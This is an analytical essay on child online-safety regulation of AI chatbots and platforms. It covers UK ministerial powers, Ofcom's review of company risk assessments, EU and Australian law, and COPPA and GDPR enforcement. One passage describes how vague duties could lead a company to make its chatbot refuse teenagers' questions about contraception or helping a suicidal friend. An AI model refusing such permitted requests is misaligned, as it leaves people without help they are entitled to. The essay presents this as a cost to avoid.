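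The main limit is that ministers may use the power only against illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI for priority offences, which are serious crimes listed in the act. Encouraging serious self-harm is a crime in the UK, and Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Act (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* records that self-harm content joined the list of priority offences on 8 January 2026. Stephenson Harwood therefore oversimplifies when it gives messages that encourage self-harm or suicide as examples of dangerous content that is not illegal.

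But the crime requires intent, and it is difficult to say who intended a sentence that a model wrote. Under the existing act, the relevant state of mind for content from an automated tool is that of whoever controls the tool. A company that runs a chatbot almost never wants its users to hurt themselves. A message that would be criminal if a malicious stranger sent it may therefore not count as illegal content when a chatbot writes it, although it could do the same harm to the reader. Unless regulations under section 216A deal with this directly, they might cover the chatbot but miss some of the conversations that led people to demand the power.

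Section 214A, created by the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, lets ministers require any specified internet service to prevent or restrict children's access to the whole service or to particular features. They can do this to protect children from a risk of harm, whether or not anything illegal is involved. The act's examples include daily time limits, curfews and restrictions on contact with strangers. In June the government said it would use age limits to keep children away from sexual chatbots and sexual features.

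This power protects only children, and it works by controlling access. A company can put romantic role-play behind an age check, but this is harder to do with a chatbot's tendency to agree with everything a child says, or with its appeals to keep talking, because neither has a separate setting.

Both powers also apply to internet services. They probably wouldn't cover a model that someone downloads and runs entirely on a laptop, because no company is providing a service over the internet when the model replies.

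No regulations under either section appear to have reached Parliament by early December 2026. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records that Lisa Nandy, the minister now responsible, was still describing next steps when she addressed the Commons on 8 September. The law requires the government to lay the first draft regulations under section 214A by June 2027, because it presented a progress statement in June 2026. If it misses that date, it must explain why and then has another six months. The government can choose whether to use its power under section 216A.

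Parliament acted faster against products built for abuse. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), the act that created section 216A also contains new offences aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material. These offences apply to companies as well as individuals.

The new powers in section 216A let ministers amend an act of Parliament by regulation, with a vote in each house but no chance for members to change the text. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes a critic who objected to such wide-ranging powers. The government defended them in the memorandum, saying that the technology moves quickly, that it did not yet have the evidence to write detailed duties, and that the alternative was to wait for another suitable bill.

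### Broader scope, vaguer duties

The EU's Digital Services Act has a gap similar to the UK's. Article 28, which requires measures to protect minors, applies to online platforms, meaning services that store what users post and spread it to the public. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on these measures, which cover chatbots built into a platform. Under the guidelines, a platform should not switch a chatbot on automatically for minors or steer them towards it, and should warn them that it is not human and can be wrong. A standalone chatbot that does not publish anything is not an online platform, so Article 28 would not apply to it. A teenager could therefore have these protections when using a chatbot inside a social network but not when using the same company's separate chatbot app.

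The Commission uses the guidelines as a benchmark when it judges compliance, but, unlike with the UK codes, a platform that follows them does not automatically count as compliant. This is useful because it leaves the Commission free to act on a risk that the guidelines missed. The drawback is that a company can follow all the guidelines and still be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act has a broader scope. Parliament passed it on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house and 36 to 23 in the Senate. The law requires companies to reduce the risk of foreseeable harm before it occurs. It sets minimum safety standards for online services and covers AI chatbots directly, along with games and apps, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026), an Associated Press report. A standalone chatbot is covered even if it has no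 search function or way to share messages.

The government had proposed a maximum penalty of 109 million Australian dollars. It needed the Greens' votes in the Senate, and agreed to their demand to raise the maximum to 5% of global revenue, which is higher for any company with revenue above about 2.2 billion Australian dollars. The deal also included a right for individuals to sue over harm, which lawyers quoted in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) discuss mainly in terms of social media.

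A wide scope brings in services that nobody is worried about. Anika Wells, the communications minister, had to clarify that the law would not cover low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website. A wide scope also makes the duty harder to define, because the same wording has to apply to a video game, a social network and a chatbot.

The law's opponents focus on this vagueness. David Brat, the US ambassador, said that "vaguely defined" harms and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, called the bill a blank cheque for political censorship and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. Brat also complained about the burden on American companies, so free expression was not his only concern, but the incentive he described is real. A company risks a very large fine for leaving up harmful content but usually risks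 nothing for removing lawful content, so it will tend to remove too much when it cannot tell which is which. In 2022, after similar objections, the UK government dropped the duties in its own bill that covered content that was legal but harmful to adults.

With a chatbot, the equivalent of removing a post is refusing to answer. A nervous company might train its model to avoid any question about sex or suicide, and the model would then refuse a 16-year-old who asked about contraception or how to help a suicidal friend. This could be harder to notice than censorship on social media, because there is no deleted post and no author to complain. The Australian law is less than two weeks old, so there is no evidence yet on whether it will have this effect. Much will depend on how precisely the regulator describes the harms.

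For frontier models, it might work better to define the services broadly and the duties narrowly. A law could cover any service that generates replies or images for users, and name the behaviour it requires or forbids. A duty not to make sexual images of real people without their consent would have covered Grok on X and in its own app, and would have given xAI no reason to refuse questions about contraception. Such a law would still miss harms nobody had thought to name, so the legislature would need a quick way to add new duties. That would probably require a power much like section 216A, which would raise the same worry about how much is left to ministers.

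## Do mandatory risk assessments make companies admit risk?

Under the Online Safety Act, how much a company must do about a harm depends largely on how much of that harm it expects. The company makes this estimate itself, in a written risk assessment, and a lower estimate usually means less work. Regulators and outside groups have now read enough UK and EU assessments to judge fairly well how candid companies are.

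### The four steps

Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* sets out a four-step process for illegal content, and Ofcom has a matching process for content that harms children. A company starts by listing every kind of harm it must assess. The children's list, in Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act*, allows for harms the act doesn't name. The company also consults Ofcom's Risk Profiles, which link the features of a service to the harms they make more likely.

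In the second step, the company estimates how likely each harm is on its service and how badly it would affect people, then gives each harm a risk level, from negligible to high. In the third, it chooses safety measures that match those levels, puts them in place and records them. In the fourth, it reports the results to senior managers, checks whether the measures work and keeps the assessment up to date. Ofcom expects a review at least once a year.

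A risk level can describe a service with or without its safeguards. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) defines inherent risk as the severity and probability of a harm before the company does anything about it, and residual risk as what remains afterwards. An app that lets any adult message any child has a high inherent risk of grooming. If the app blocks strangers by default, the residual risk is lower, but only if the block works and children can't easily switch it off. Ofcom expects companies to give residual levels, according to *What can we learn*, a summary of the regulator's advice by the law firm Wiggin. Every rating therefore includes a claim about how well the company's safeguards work.

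The act requires each assessment to be "suitable and sufficient", a phrase British employers know from workplace safety law. In practice, Ofcom mainly checks whether the company has assessed each kind of harm separately and whether its risk levels fit the evidence. A company can meet this standard and still report a high risk. Wiggin describes an example that Ofcom presented as good practice, in which a video games company moderated its players and gave them safety controls but still rated its residual risk of illegal hate speech as high because of the service's size and the reports it received about voice chat.

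### Ofcom reads 104 records

The main evidence on the first year comes from Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025), which reviewed 104 records that the regulator requested from companies, 72 on illegal content and 32 on harm to children. The records totalled more than 10,000 pages, according to Katten's *New Year New Risk Assessment*. Almost all the companies met their procedural duties and sent their records on time, and many records were of high quality. Ofcom's concerns were about substance, and it named five areas for improvement.

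Ofcom wanted companies to assess every kind of illegal and harmful content. Many records did not clearly cover each of the 17 kinds of priority illegal content separately. Companies often sorted risks by their own terms of service instead, which left gaps for offences the terms didn't mention, such as controlling or coercive behaviour. Some children's records treated suicide and self-harm as a single harm. According to *What Ofcom’s Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments*, an account of an Ofcom official's talk published by Resolver, a firm that sells compliance services, this kind of grouping sometimes led to scores below the real risk.

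Ofcom also wanted a better analysis of each service's features. Most companies listed the expected risk factors, but few made much use of them. Many services with encrypted messaging, for instance, had not looked closely at how encryption might raise the risk of particular crimes. Several services with recommender systems did not explain how they dealt with the added risk of self-harm content.

The third area was confidence in safeguards. Companies described their moderation and policies but gave very little evidence that these worked. This is probably the most serious weakness, because a residual rating subtracts the effect of the safeguards from the inherent risk, and a company can't know how much to subtract without knowing how well its safeguards work.

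The fourth was evidence more generally. Companies made little use of their own users' complaints, which Ofcom considers core evidence. Some took a lack of data about a harm as a sign that it was rare. Too many estimated the number of children on their service from the ages users had typed in, although children can easily lie about their age.

Finally, Ofcom wanted clearer responsibility within each company. In 69 of the 104 records, the company named nobody as responsible for the assessment. Resolver reports that 29% of illegal content records and 44% of children's records did name someone. These are about 21 and 14 records, and the total of 35 matches Ofcom's figure.

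Most companies in this sample had the largest audiences or the highest risks in their sector, so Ofcom was already in contact with them. For the great majority of services the act covers, it is quite possible that nobody outside the company has ever read the assessment.

### One high rating in 69

The Molly Rose Foundation is a suicide prevention charity set up in memory of Molly Russell, who died at 14 after seeing large amounts of self-harm and suicide content online. The charity reads the same records much more harshly. According to its *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), no platform rated itself high risk for content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders, and the vast majority rated themselves low risk for suicide and self-harm. Only one of 69 assessments of illegal content gave a high risk rating for the crime of encouraging or assisting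 suicide. One major platform rated itself low risk for every harm it analysed.

The charity refers to 69 illegal content assessments and 34 children's assessments, while Ofcom counted 72 and 32. The charity doesn't explain the difference. Ofcom found that many records did not cover every offence separately, so three companies may have given no rating for suicide offences. That would explain the charity's lower count of illegal content assessments, but not its higher count of children's assessments. Perhaps a few children's records covered more than one service. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since the result for children's assessments is none out of either 32 or 34.

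It is harder to say whether the low ratings were wrong. The charity points to its own survey, in which more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content on six of the largest sites in the previous week. Even if no teenager saw it on more than one site, at least one of the six must have shown it to more than 5% of the teenagers surveyed, which is difficult to call a low risk. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens’ exposure to harmful content?* (2026) reports a later survey in which 34% had seen content the charity considers high risk. The charity campaigns for a stronger law and drew up these categories itself, and some of the posts it counted may have done little harm. But the companies could have answered with their own figures, and Ofcom's review suggests that few had good ones.

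A company might also have honestly reached a low rating by measuring harm as a share of views. Even if only one video in 2,000 promotes self-harm, a teenager who watches 200 videos a day would see one every ten days on average, and a recommender system could show more of them to teenagers who linger on them. Katten reports that Ofcom told companies to give more weight to the effect on users, including how many people a large service could expose to harm.

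### What happened to Snap

Ofcom told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns about their assessments, and asked five companies to reconsider their risk levels. All 11 platforms sent revised versions or further information. The Molly Rose Foundation called Ofcom's response far too weak. It argued that Ofcom had tacitly accepted most of the low ratings by not challenging them, and that companies would learn from the private discussions not to expect public enforcement.

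Snapchat's case gives some support to both sides. After Ofcom raised concerns about the app's illegal content assessment, its owner, Snap, sent a revised version that did not resolve them. According to Ofcom's *Snap Inc’s compliance assurances to address concerns* (2026), Snap had still not given an overall risk level for every priority offence, and some of the levels it had given might not have reflected how likely the offences were. Snap's senior managers promised a full review only after Ofcom said it was considering enforcement. Ofcom then gave the company a final chance to fix the problems without a formal investigation, a process it calls compliance remediation.

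On 1 December 2025, Snap submitted a new record in which it reassessed the risk level of every harm it had identified. Ofcom saw significant changes and closed the case in January, but took no view on whether the new assessment complied with the act. Ofcom (2026) said the new levels would require Snap to introduce a broad range of safety measures. None of the other ten platforms went through compliance remediation. Ofcom's private pressure therefore made one large company admit more risk, but only at the third attempt and under threat of an investigation.

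Snap's product seems to have changed too. In 2026 Snap agreed to adopt all the measures against grooming that Ofcom's illegal content codes recommend, according to SCL's *Tech firms commit to stronger anti-grooming measures in response to Ofcom demands*. By default, adult strangers will no longer be able to contact children. Parliament intended this sequence, in which an honest risk rating leads to a safer default, but Snap might have agreed whatever its assessment contained, because Ofcom had also directly demanded stronger protection from grooming. Five services also promised to send Ofcom their updated assessments before making significant changes, so Ofcom may now learn about some risky features before they reach children.

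On 1 April 2026, Ofcom sent 30 companies legally binding requests for their second-year records. The requests cover 43 services and more than 70 assessments, with a deadline of 31 July (Ofcom, *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design*, 2026). Ofcom does not appear to have published any findings from these records by early December, so it is not yet known whether companies rated themselves more honestly the second time. The largest services must also publish summaries of their assessments, which will let outsiders compare the ratings.

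Suicide risk ratings will be difficult to compare between the two rounds. Self-harm became a priority offence in between, and under Ofcom's *New priority offences serious self harm and cyberflashing* companies now give suicide and self-harm offences a single overall level. If more of them report a high risk for the combined category than the one in 69 that did so for suicide alone, the cause could be greater honesty or the broader category. Ofcom could avoid this confusion by publishing the reasons for each rating that changed.

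The ratings matter less than what children see. Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), the first in a series the law requires at least every three years, found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content. This suggests that the first round of assessments had made little difference to children by then. That is some evidence against mandatory assessments, though the companies Ofcom had pushed hardest had not had long to act on their new ratings.

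### Three rounds in the EU

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess their systemic risks every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Companies must also pay for independent audits and publish their risk assessments, whereas in the UK such documents have mostly stayed with the regulator.

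The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties group based in The Hague, has read three rounds of DSA risk assessments, from 2023 to 2025, for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* focuses on fundamental rights. Although each assessment was more than 100 pages long, ECNL found that the companies generally listed their categories and criteria but did not say what level of risk they considered acceptable or which metrics they used to judge each risk. TikTok rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as medium without saying which rights were most affected, or how. X sorted its risks into three tiers but gave no thresholds.

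When the companies did give figures, these often didn't support their claims. X described its measures against illegal content as robust, but its only statistic concerned a label that restricts how widely a post can spread. Users appealed against about 2% of these labels, and X reversed 1% of the decisions they challenged, which it interpreted as roughly 99% accuracy. For every 10,000 labelled posts, that means about 200 appeals and two reversals. The 99% figure doesn't cover the other 9,800 labels, some of which users may not have bothered to challenge, or illegal posts that X never labelled. YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 moderation decisions that users challenged in the first half of 2025. By X's reasoning, YouTube would be right only 49% of the time, which is hardly believable because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. The share of successful appeals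 also depends on how willing a company is to admit a mistake.

Watolla, a researcher at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute in Berlin, found a similar problem in how Facebook calculated its residual risk. In its 2024 report, Facebook put the inherent risk of child sexual abuse material at tier 5, hate speech at tier 4 and intellectual property infringement at tier 2. After counting its safeguards, it put all three at tier 2. These ratings could be correct, since Facebook probably works much harder to remove abuse images than pirated films, but readers learn only how much the company believes its safeguards reduced each risk. Comparing platforms doesn't help much either, because Snapchat rated severity on a three-point scale, Pinterest used a four-point scale, and Google used none.

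ECNL worries that platforms remove too much lawful speech, while the Molly Rose Foundation worries that they leave up too much harmful content. Despite these different concerns, both complain that companies give risk ratings without enough evidence to test them. This suggests that the problem lies in the assessments, not in their readers' politics.

### Can repeated review fix them?

Early assessments may be bad simply because they are early. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (Eder, 2024) made the fullest case for patience before anyone outside had read the first EU reports. Eder, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that the European Commission should not define in detail what counts as an acceptable risk to public debate, because it is a public body bound by guarantees of free expression and such a definition could easily become a government standard for speech. Eder wants the Commission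 to manage a process instead. Companies would publish their assessments, auditors and regulators would review them, civil society groups would criticise them, and companies would have to respond in the next round. Eder calls this a "virtuous loop" and expects the standards to become more precise each round.

The first three EU rounds fit this theory only in part. ECNL found the assessments better structured and easier to read, and four of the five platforms now have a separate section on fundamental rights, but it found no meaningful improvement in content. Companies did not respond to published research by critics such as Amnesty. Regulators also contributed little. A board of national regulators publishes an annual report that should identify the main risks and the best ways to reduce them. Watolla found that in its first report, the board mostly summarised what companies and campaigners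 had already published and avoided judging whether any measure worked.

In the UK, repeated review got a faster response from at least one company. Snap rewrote its ratings in less than a year, after a regulator told it specifically what was wrong and threatened to investigate. But outside groups could not read the UK records, so they had little information to use. Eder's loop probably needs published assessments and a reviewer that can reject a bad one. It also takes time, and delay is a bigger problem for AI than for social media. The first EU assessments were due in August 2023, and Eder did not expect the public to see them until autumn 2024. A chatbot company could replace its model several times in a year, and critics would then be correcting the assessment of a product that no longer existed.

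### The price of an honest answer

Inexperience explains some poor assessments, but companies also have a financial reason to rate risks as low. Many of the measures in Ofcom's codes apply only to services with a medium or high risk of the relevant harm, so a high rating commits a company to spending money. A company that rates a risk as low avoids these measures and can still claim the safe harbour for following the codes. It remains liable for a bad assessment, but someone has to show that it was bad.

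A high rating also creates evidence. If a company writes in March that its recommender poses a high risk of showing self-harm content to 13-year-olds, and a 13-year-old is hurt in September, her family's lawyers will ask for that page. "We knew" is an expensive thing to have put in writing, particularly in Australia, where individuals will be able to sue under the new duty of care. (In the US, companies have gone further and argued that the constitution protects them from having to write such assessments at all.)

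Understating a risk can also backfire in court if internal emails show that staff thought the risk was higher. A cautious lawyer may therefore think it safest to make sure that staff never learn how serious the risk is. A company that doesn't study how its product affects teenagers has no alarming results to disclose and can rate the risk "low" without lying. AI companies that write risk reports about their own models have much the same incentive not to investigate.

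The penalties have not been large enough to change this calculation. Most of the 11 platforms whose assessments concerned Ofcom only had to send a better version or more information. Ofcom has fined the message board 4chan for failing to carry out a suitable and sufficient assessment, among other failures. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom releases public 4chan decision under UK online safety rules*, it imposed a separate and much larger penalty for failing to protect children from pornography. A large platform can expect Ofcom to read its assessment but probably won't be fined over it, while a small platform could reasonably gamble that nobody will read its assessment.

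Ofcom has one rule that directly discourages wilful ignorance. When the evidence is inconclusive, companies should choose the higher risk level, and they may choose "negligible" only if the evidence shows that the harm is impossible or extremely unlikely. If Ofcom enforced this strictly, a company that had done no research would have to rate itself high risk and adopt the expensive measures, so doing the research could save it money. The first-year records suggest that many companies ignored the rule.

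A blunter remedy is to attach some duties to features instead of risk ratings. For example, a regulator could require every messaging service open to children to block adult strangers by default, whatever level of risk the company reports. The company would gain nothing by understating the risk of grooming. This is close to how a design code works, and it suits risks that come from an identifiable feature. But it would burden some small and harmless services, and it wouldn't help with risks that regulators don't yet understand, which are the main reason to ask companies for an assessment.

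### Two entries for the same chatbot

Emotional dependence on a general chatbot is a risk of this kind. It builds up over many conversations, experts don't agree on how to measure it, and a company could easily fill a page with reassuring generalities. UK law does not currently require most standalone chatbots to assess it. If it did, two companies with identical products might submit these entries (all the figures are invented):

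| Part of the entry | Uncheckable version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Some users may form strong attachments | The chatbot encourages a child to replace friends or family with it |
| Inherent risk | Medium | High, because it remembers personal conversations and is available all night |
| Metric | Feedback from users and leading experts | Share of 1,000 test conversations, each spread over several sessions with a simulated lonely 14-year-old, in which outside raters find such encouragement |
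| Threshold | None | Low below 0.5%, medium from 0.5% to 2%, high above 2% |
| Latest result | Robust safeguards are in place | 14 of 1,000 conversations, or 1.4% |
| Residual risk | Low | High, because the true rate could be above 2% |
| Trigger for action | We keep the risk under review | While the rating is high, personal memory stays off for under-18s and no new model version is released to them |
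| Responsible person | Trust and safety team | A named executive who reports to the board each quarter |

The first entry would fit almost any chatbot, and no observation could prove it wrong. A regulator could reject it as too vague, but would have no measurement to check. Anyone with the test scripts and access to the product could repeat the measurement in the second entry and might find that the entry is false. If the company released a new model to children while the rating was high, it would plainly have broken its own commitment.

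The second entry also has problems. Nobody knows what rate of such replies does serious harm, so the 2% threshold is partly a guess. The company wrote the scripts, so it could train its model to respond well only to lonely 14-year-olds who sound like the ones in the test. The test also covers only what the chatbot says, so it can't show whether children become dependent on it. A second metric could track how many children use the chatbot after midnight on ten or more nights a month, though some of them might not be dependent on it. Still, a critic can dispute each of these choices and propose a better one, which is roughly what Eder's loop requires.

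The observed failure rate of 1.4% falls within the medium band, but 1,000 conversations are too few to justify a medium rating. Chance alone could easily produce 14 failures if the true rate were anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.3%. Because the company can't rule out a rate above 2%, it should choose the high rating under Ofcom's rule on inconclusive evidence. If it found 140 failures in 10,000 conversations, the plausible range would narrow to roughly 1.2% to 1.6%, and it could justify a medium rating. Running the extra 9,000 conversations would cost the company far less than keeping its new model away from every user under 18.

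## What has the enforcement of children's privacy law achieved?

COPPA, the US children's privacy law of 1998, has the longest enforcement record of any children's online law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it to win large fines and deletion orders, and has made some companies destroy algorithms built from children's data. But COPPA also gives companies a reason not to find out how old their users are. Similarly, companies that rate their own risks have a reason not to study them too closely. In Europe, data protection regulators have used more general privacy laws against chatbots.

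### Whom COPPA covers

A general-audience service has COPPA duties only towards users it actually knows are under 13, but a service directed to children must treat every visitor as a child. The FTC decides whether a service is directed to children by weighing all the circumstances, including the service's content and actual audience.

Some services attract children without aiming mainly at them, such as a drawing app with cartoon characters. The Federal Trade Commission calls these mixed-audience services and defined the term in 2025. Such services may ask visitors their age before collecting other data, and then apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13. The question must be neutral, so the form can't start at 18 or encourage visitors to lie.

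Under COPPA, a parent's consent counts only if the company gets it by a method likely to reach an adult. Addae and colleagues list signed forms, payment card checks, video calls and government ID. All of these cost money and put off customers, since many parents won't send a game company a copy of their passport. Most large general services therefore ban under-13s in their terms, and have no duties under COPPA to a child who enters a false date of birth unless they learn that the child is under 13.

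### An incentive not to know

A lawsuit by 29 US states against Meta shows how this works inside a company. *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes an internal Meta memo from 2020, which warned that failing to act on knowledge of under-13 users put COPPA compliance at risk and that this "incentivizes not knowing". Meta linked some accounts that probably belonged to the same person and used the links for advertising. The states said it chose not to use them to find more accounts belonging to children it had already identified.

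Meta replied that it had suspicions, not knowledge. When users changed their date of birth to one that made them under 13, Meta disabled the account and gave them 30 days to prove their age. Meta presented an employee's report that 70% of these accounts seemed to belong to people involved in fraud who were trying to get the evidence deleted. The judge pointed out that Meta didn't claim this of all such accounts. Meta also said it had not sought consent from the parents of children "whom Meta does not know exist".

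The law partly addresses this. Courts can infer actual knowledge from circumstantial evidence, and they treat "willful blindness" (taking deliberate steps to avoid learning a fact) as knowledge. But a regulator may need years of access to internal documents to prove knowledge. In the states' case against Meta, the judge left the question for trial in June 2026. PBS reports that Meta settled with the states soon after the trial began, so the case is unlikely to produce a clear rule.

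Until recently, COPPA also made it legally risky for a company to check ages properly. A selfie of a child is personal information, so a company that used one to estimate a visitor's age might need a parent's consent before it knew whether the visitor was a child. In its 2025 amendments the FTC declined to make an exception. It changed its approach on 25 February 2026, when its two commissioners approved a policy statement, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Won’t Bring Privacy Cases Over Age Verification Tech* (2026). The FTC will not bring COPPA cases over data that general or mixed-audience services collect only to determine age. Loeb & Loeb (2026), a law firm, lists conditions that include reasonable security and deletion of the data after the check. This removes a penalty for finding out, but a company that learns a user is 11 still takes on all of COPPA's duties. (California's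 age signals, which operating systems will send to apps, should make ignorance harder to claim.)

Chatbots make the knowledge test even harder to apply. A child might never state her age but mention her fourth-grade teacher, her tenth birthday party and her bedtime in one evening. The model may adjust its replies to suit a ten-year-old while the company maintains that it does not know she is a child. The FTC said in 1999 that an operator can gain actual knowledge from questions that reveal age indirectly. It is unclear whether text that only a model has processed counts as the company's knowledge, and a badly drafted rule on this could encourage companies to make their models worse at detecting children.

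### Training AI on children's data

The amended COPPA rule took effect in June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. A company now needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In commentary quoted in Data Protection Report (2025), a law firm's blog, the FTC says that disclosures to train or develop AI are not integral.

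A homework app for under-13s might run on another company's frontier model. The app has to send a pupil's question to that company to get an answer, so it can reasonably call that disclosure integral to the service. If the company also wants to train its next model on the question, the app needs a parent's separate consent, and the child can still use the app if the parent refuses.

The amendments don't ban a company from training its own AI on children's data, but the company still needs consent and may keep the data only as long as a specific purpose reasonably requires. The possibility of using a child's conversations to train a future model is therefore a poor reason to store them indefinitely.

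In the Meta case, the states alleged that Meta had trained generative AI models on data from accounts it had flagged as under 13. Meta said it marked such data as off limits for business purposes, and the judge left this factual dispute for trial. But she rejected Meta's argument that COPPA doesn't cover data collected before the company knew the child's age. Under her ruling, a company that learns a child's age can't keep or use the data it already has without complying with the law. This matters for AI companies because they often collect conversations before they determine who wrote them, if they determine it at all.

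### Fines and what came with them

The size of a fine or settlement is a poor guide to what the company had to change. The first three cases below are the best known of the past decade, and the last two show where US enforcement stood in 2025 and 2026.

| Case | Payment | Data practice | Product design |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2019 | $170 million | Notice and consent for data from children's channels | A system for channel owners to label children's videos |
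| Epic Games, maker of *Fortnite*, 2022 | $275 million, plus $245 million in refunds over deceptive purchase screens | Delete data collected from children without consent | Voice and text chat off by default for children and teenagers |
| Amazon Alexa, 2023 | $25 million | Delete inactive children's profiles; no training on recordings that users asked it to delete | Little |
| Disney, 2025 | $10 million | Notice and consent | A programme to label its YouTube videos correctly |
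| TikTok, 2026 (proposed) | $400 million | None announced | None announced |

YouTube's payment equalled roughly nine hours of its parent company's revenue that year. The labels had a much larger effect. From January 2020, YouTube stopped showing personalised advertising on videos labelled as made for children and switched off comments on them. The economist Garrett Johnson and three colleagues later found that creators of children's channels responded by producing about 13% less content, and that views of those channels fell by 22%. The order therefore changed conduct, but it also left children who liked the videos with less new content to watch.

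It also gave the FTC something it could check. The complaint against Disney alleged that it had failed to label some videos as made for children, which let YouTube collect viewers' data and target advertising at them, according to National Law Review's *Court Approves Order Requiring Disney to Pay $10MM* (2026). Disney must review its labelling programme every year. The law firm Reed Smith notes that Disney may phase the programme out if YouTube adopts adequate age assurance and Disney uses it. That provision is sensible because the technology may soon improve.

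The Epic order went furthest into product design. *Fortnite* had connected children with strangers through live chat that was on by default. The FTC challenged this under its general power against unfair and deceptive business practices (section 5 of the FTC Act), not under COPPA. It also relied on that power in January 2025 against the developers of the game *Genshin Impact*, who agreed to pay $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes (paid random prizes) to under-16s without parental consent, according to a round-up on Mondaq. These two cases are the closest parallels to a behavioural duty in this set, and neither design change depended on showing that a company had mishandled data.

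Amazon's case is the most relevant to AI training. The FTC said the company had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, partly to improve its speech recognition, and had not fully honoured parents' deletion requests. The order restricted Amazon's use of data it should have deleted, but the company could keep the models it had already trained.

### TikTok and the $100 million order

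TikTok's case shows the risk of relying on one settlement to control a company for a decade. In 2019 its predecessor, Musical.ly, paid $5.7 million and accepted a court order. The company had to obey COPPA, take down videos made by under-13s, and destroy improperly collected data or get parental consent for it (Constantin, 2026, *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*). Its reporting and record-keeping duties run until 2029.

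Five years later the Justice Department sued, alleging that since 2019 TikTok had knowingly let children create accounts and interact with adults. Fairplay, a US children's campaign group, says in its *Statement on the DOJ’s $400 million settlement with TikTok & ByteDance* (2026) that the suit was for violating the 2019 order. TikTok settled in August 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It agreed to pay $300 million immediately, and another $100 million only if a court ended the 2019 order.

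The government argued that TikTok had changed its ownership, management and privacy practices enough to make the order unnecessary. In a tentative ruling quoted by AsiaOne's *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* (2026), Judge George Wu wrote that without more detail he could not tell whether the changes were "a durable remedy". He rejected the settlement on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

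Release from supervision was worth up to $100 million to TikTok, about 17 times what Musical.ly paid in 2019, even though the order required less than three more years of reporting. This suggests that companies take continuing obligations seriously, including those they are accused of ignoring. It also suggests that a regulator keen to announce a record sum may be tempted to end such obligations in exchange for payment.

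### European privacy law reaches chatbots

Europe's GDPR requires a lawful basis for using anyone's personal data, so regulators there don't have to prove that a company knew a user was a child. The regulation also lets them stop a company from using data while they investigate.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did this to the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023. Replika's developer, Luka, said it excluded minors but had no effective way of doing so. The authority was also worried about what the chatbot said to children and emotionally fragile users, although its legal powers concerned their data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) treats age verification as the most immediate compliance test for companion apps after this fine.

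At the end of March 2023 the Garante issued a similar order against ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy. It returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age question and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training. The Garante did not conclude its formal case until December 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for lacking age verification. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

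The temporary order achieved more in a month than the fine did in three years. Few other regulators have changed a general AI product so quickly. But the changes concerned notices, users' ages and data rights, and did not require ChatGPT to answer anyone differently.

The UK's ICO took a gentler approach to My AI, the chatbot that Snap added to Snapchat in early 2023. The case concerned Snap's data protection impact assessment. In October 2023 the ICO said in a preliminary notice that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks before launch, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. Snap revised the assessment and showed the ICO its safeguards, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a fine or a ban.

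Snap had a strong reason to improve its risk assessment of My AI, because the ICO had said it might order the company to stop offering the chatbot in the UK. Still, millions of people used My AI while Snap was assessing its risks. The case shows that a regulator can review an AI product's risk assessment and get the company to improve it. It is weaker evidence that the review made the chatbot safer, since nobody published a comparison of its replies before and after.

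### Lawful data, harmful replies

Almost any company that trains a frontier model or stores conversations handles personal data, so privacy regulators can investigate most of the industry without waiting for an AI law. They can demand records and sometimes stop the service. But much of the behaviour that worries people involves no misuse of data. Suppose a parent gives valid consent for a companion app, and the company collects little data, secures it well and deletes it on time. If the chatbot then tells the child to keep their friendship secret from her mother, COPPA does not prohibit that message. The law is even less relevant when the user is a lonely adult, or when someone asks a model for help with a cyberattack.

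The FTC has begun to look beyond how companies handle data. In January 2025 campaign groups sent it a complaint accusing Replika of deceptive marketing and manipulative design. On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how they test for harm before and after release, how they approve characters, how they make money from engagement and what they do with conversations.

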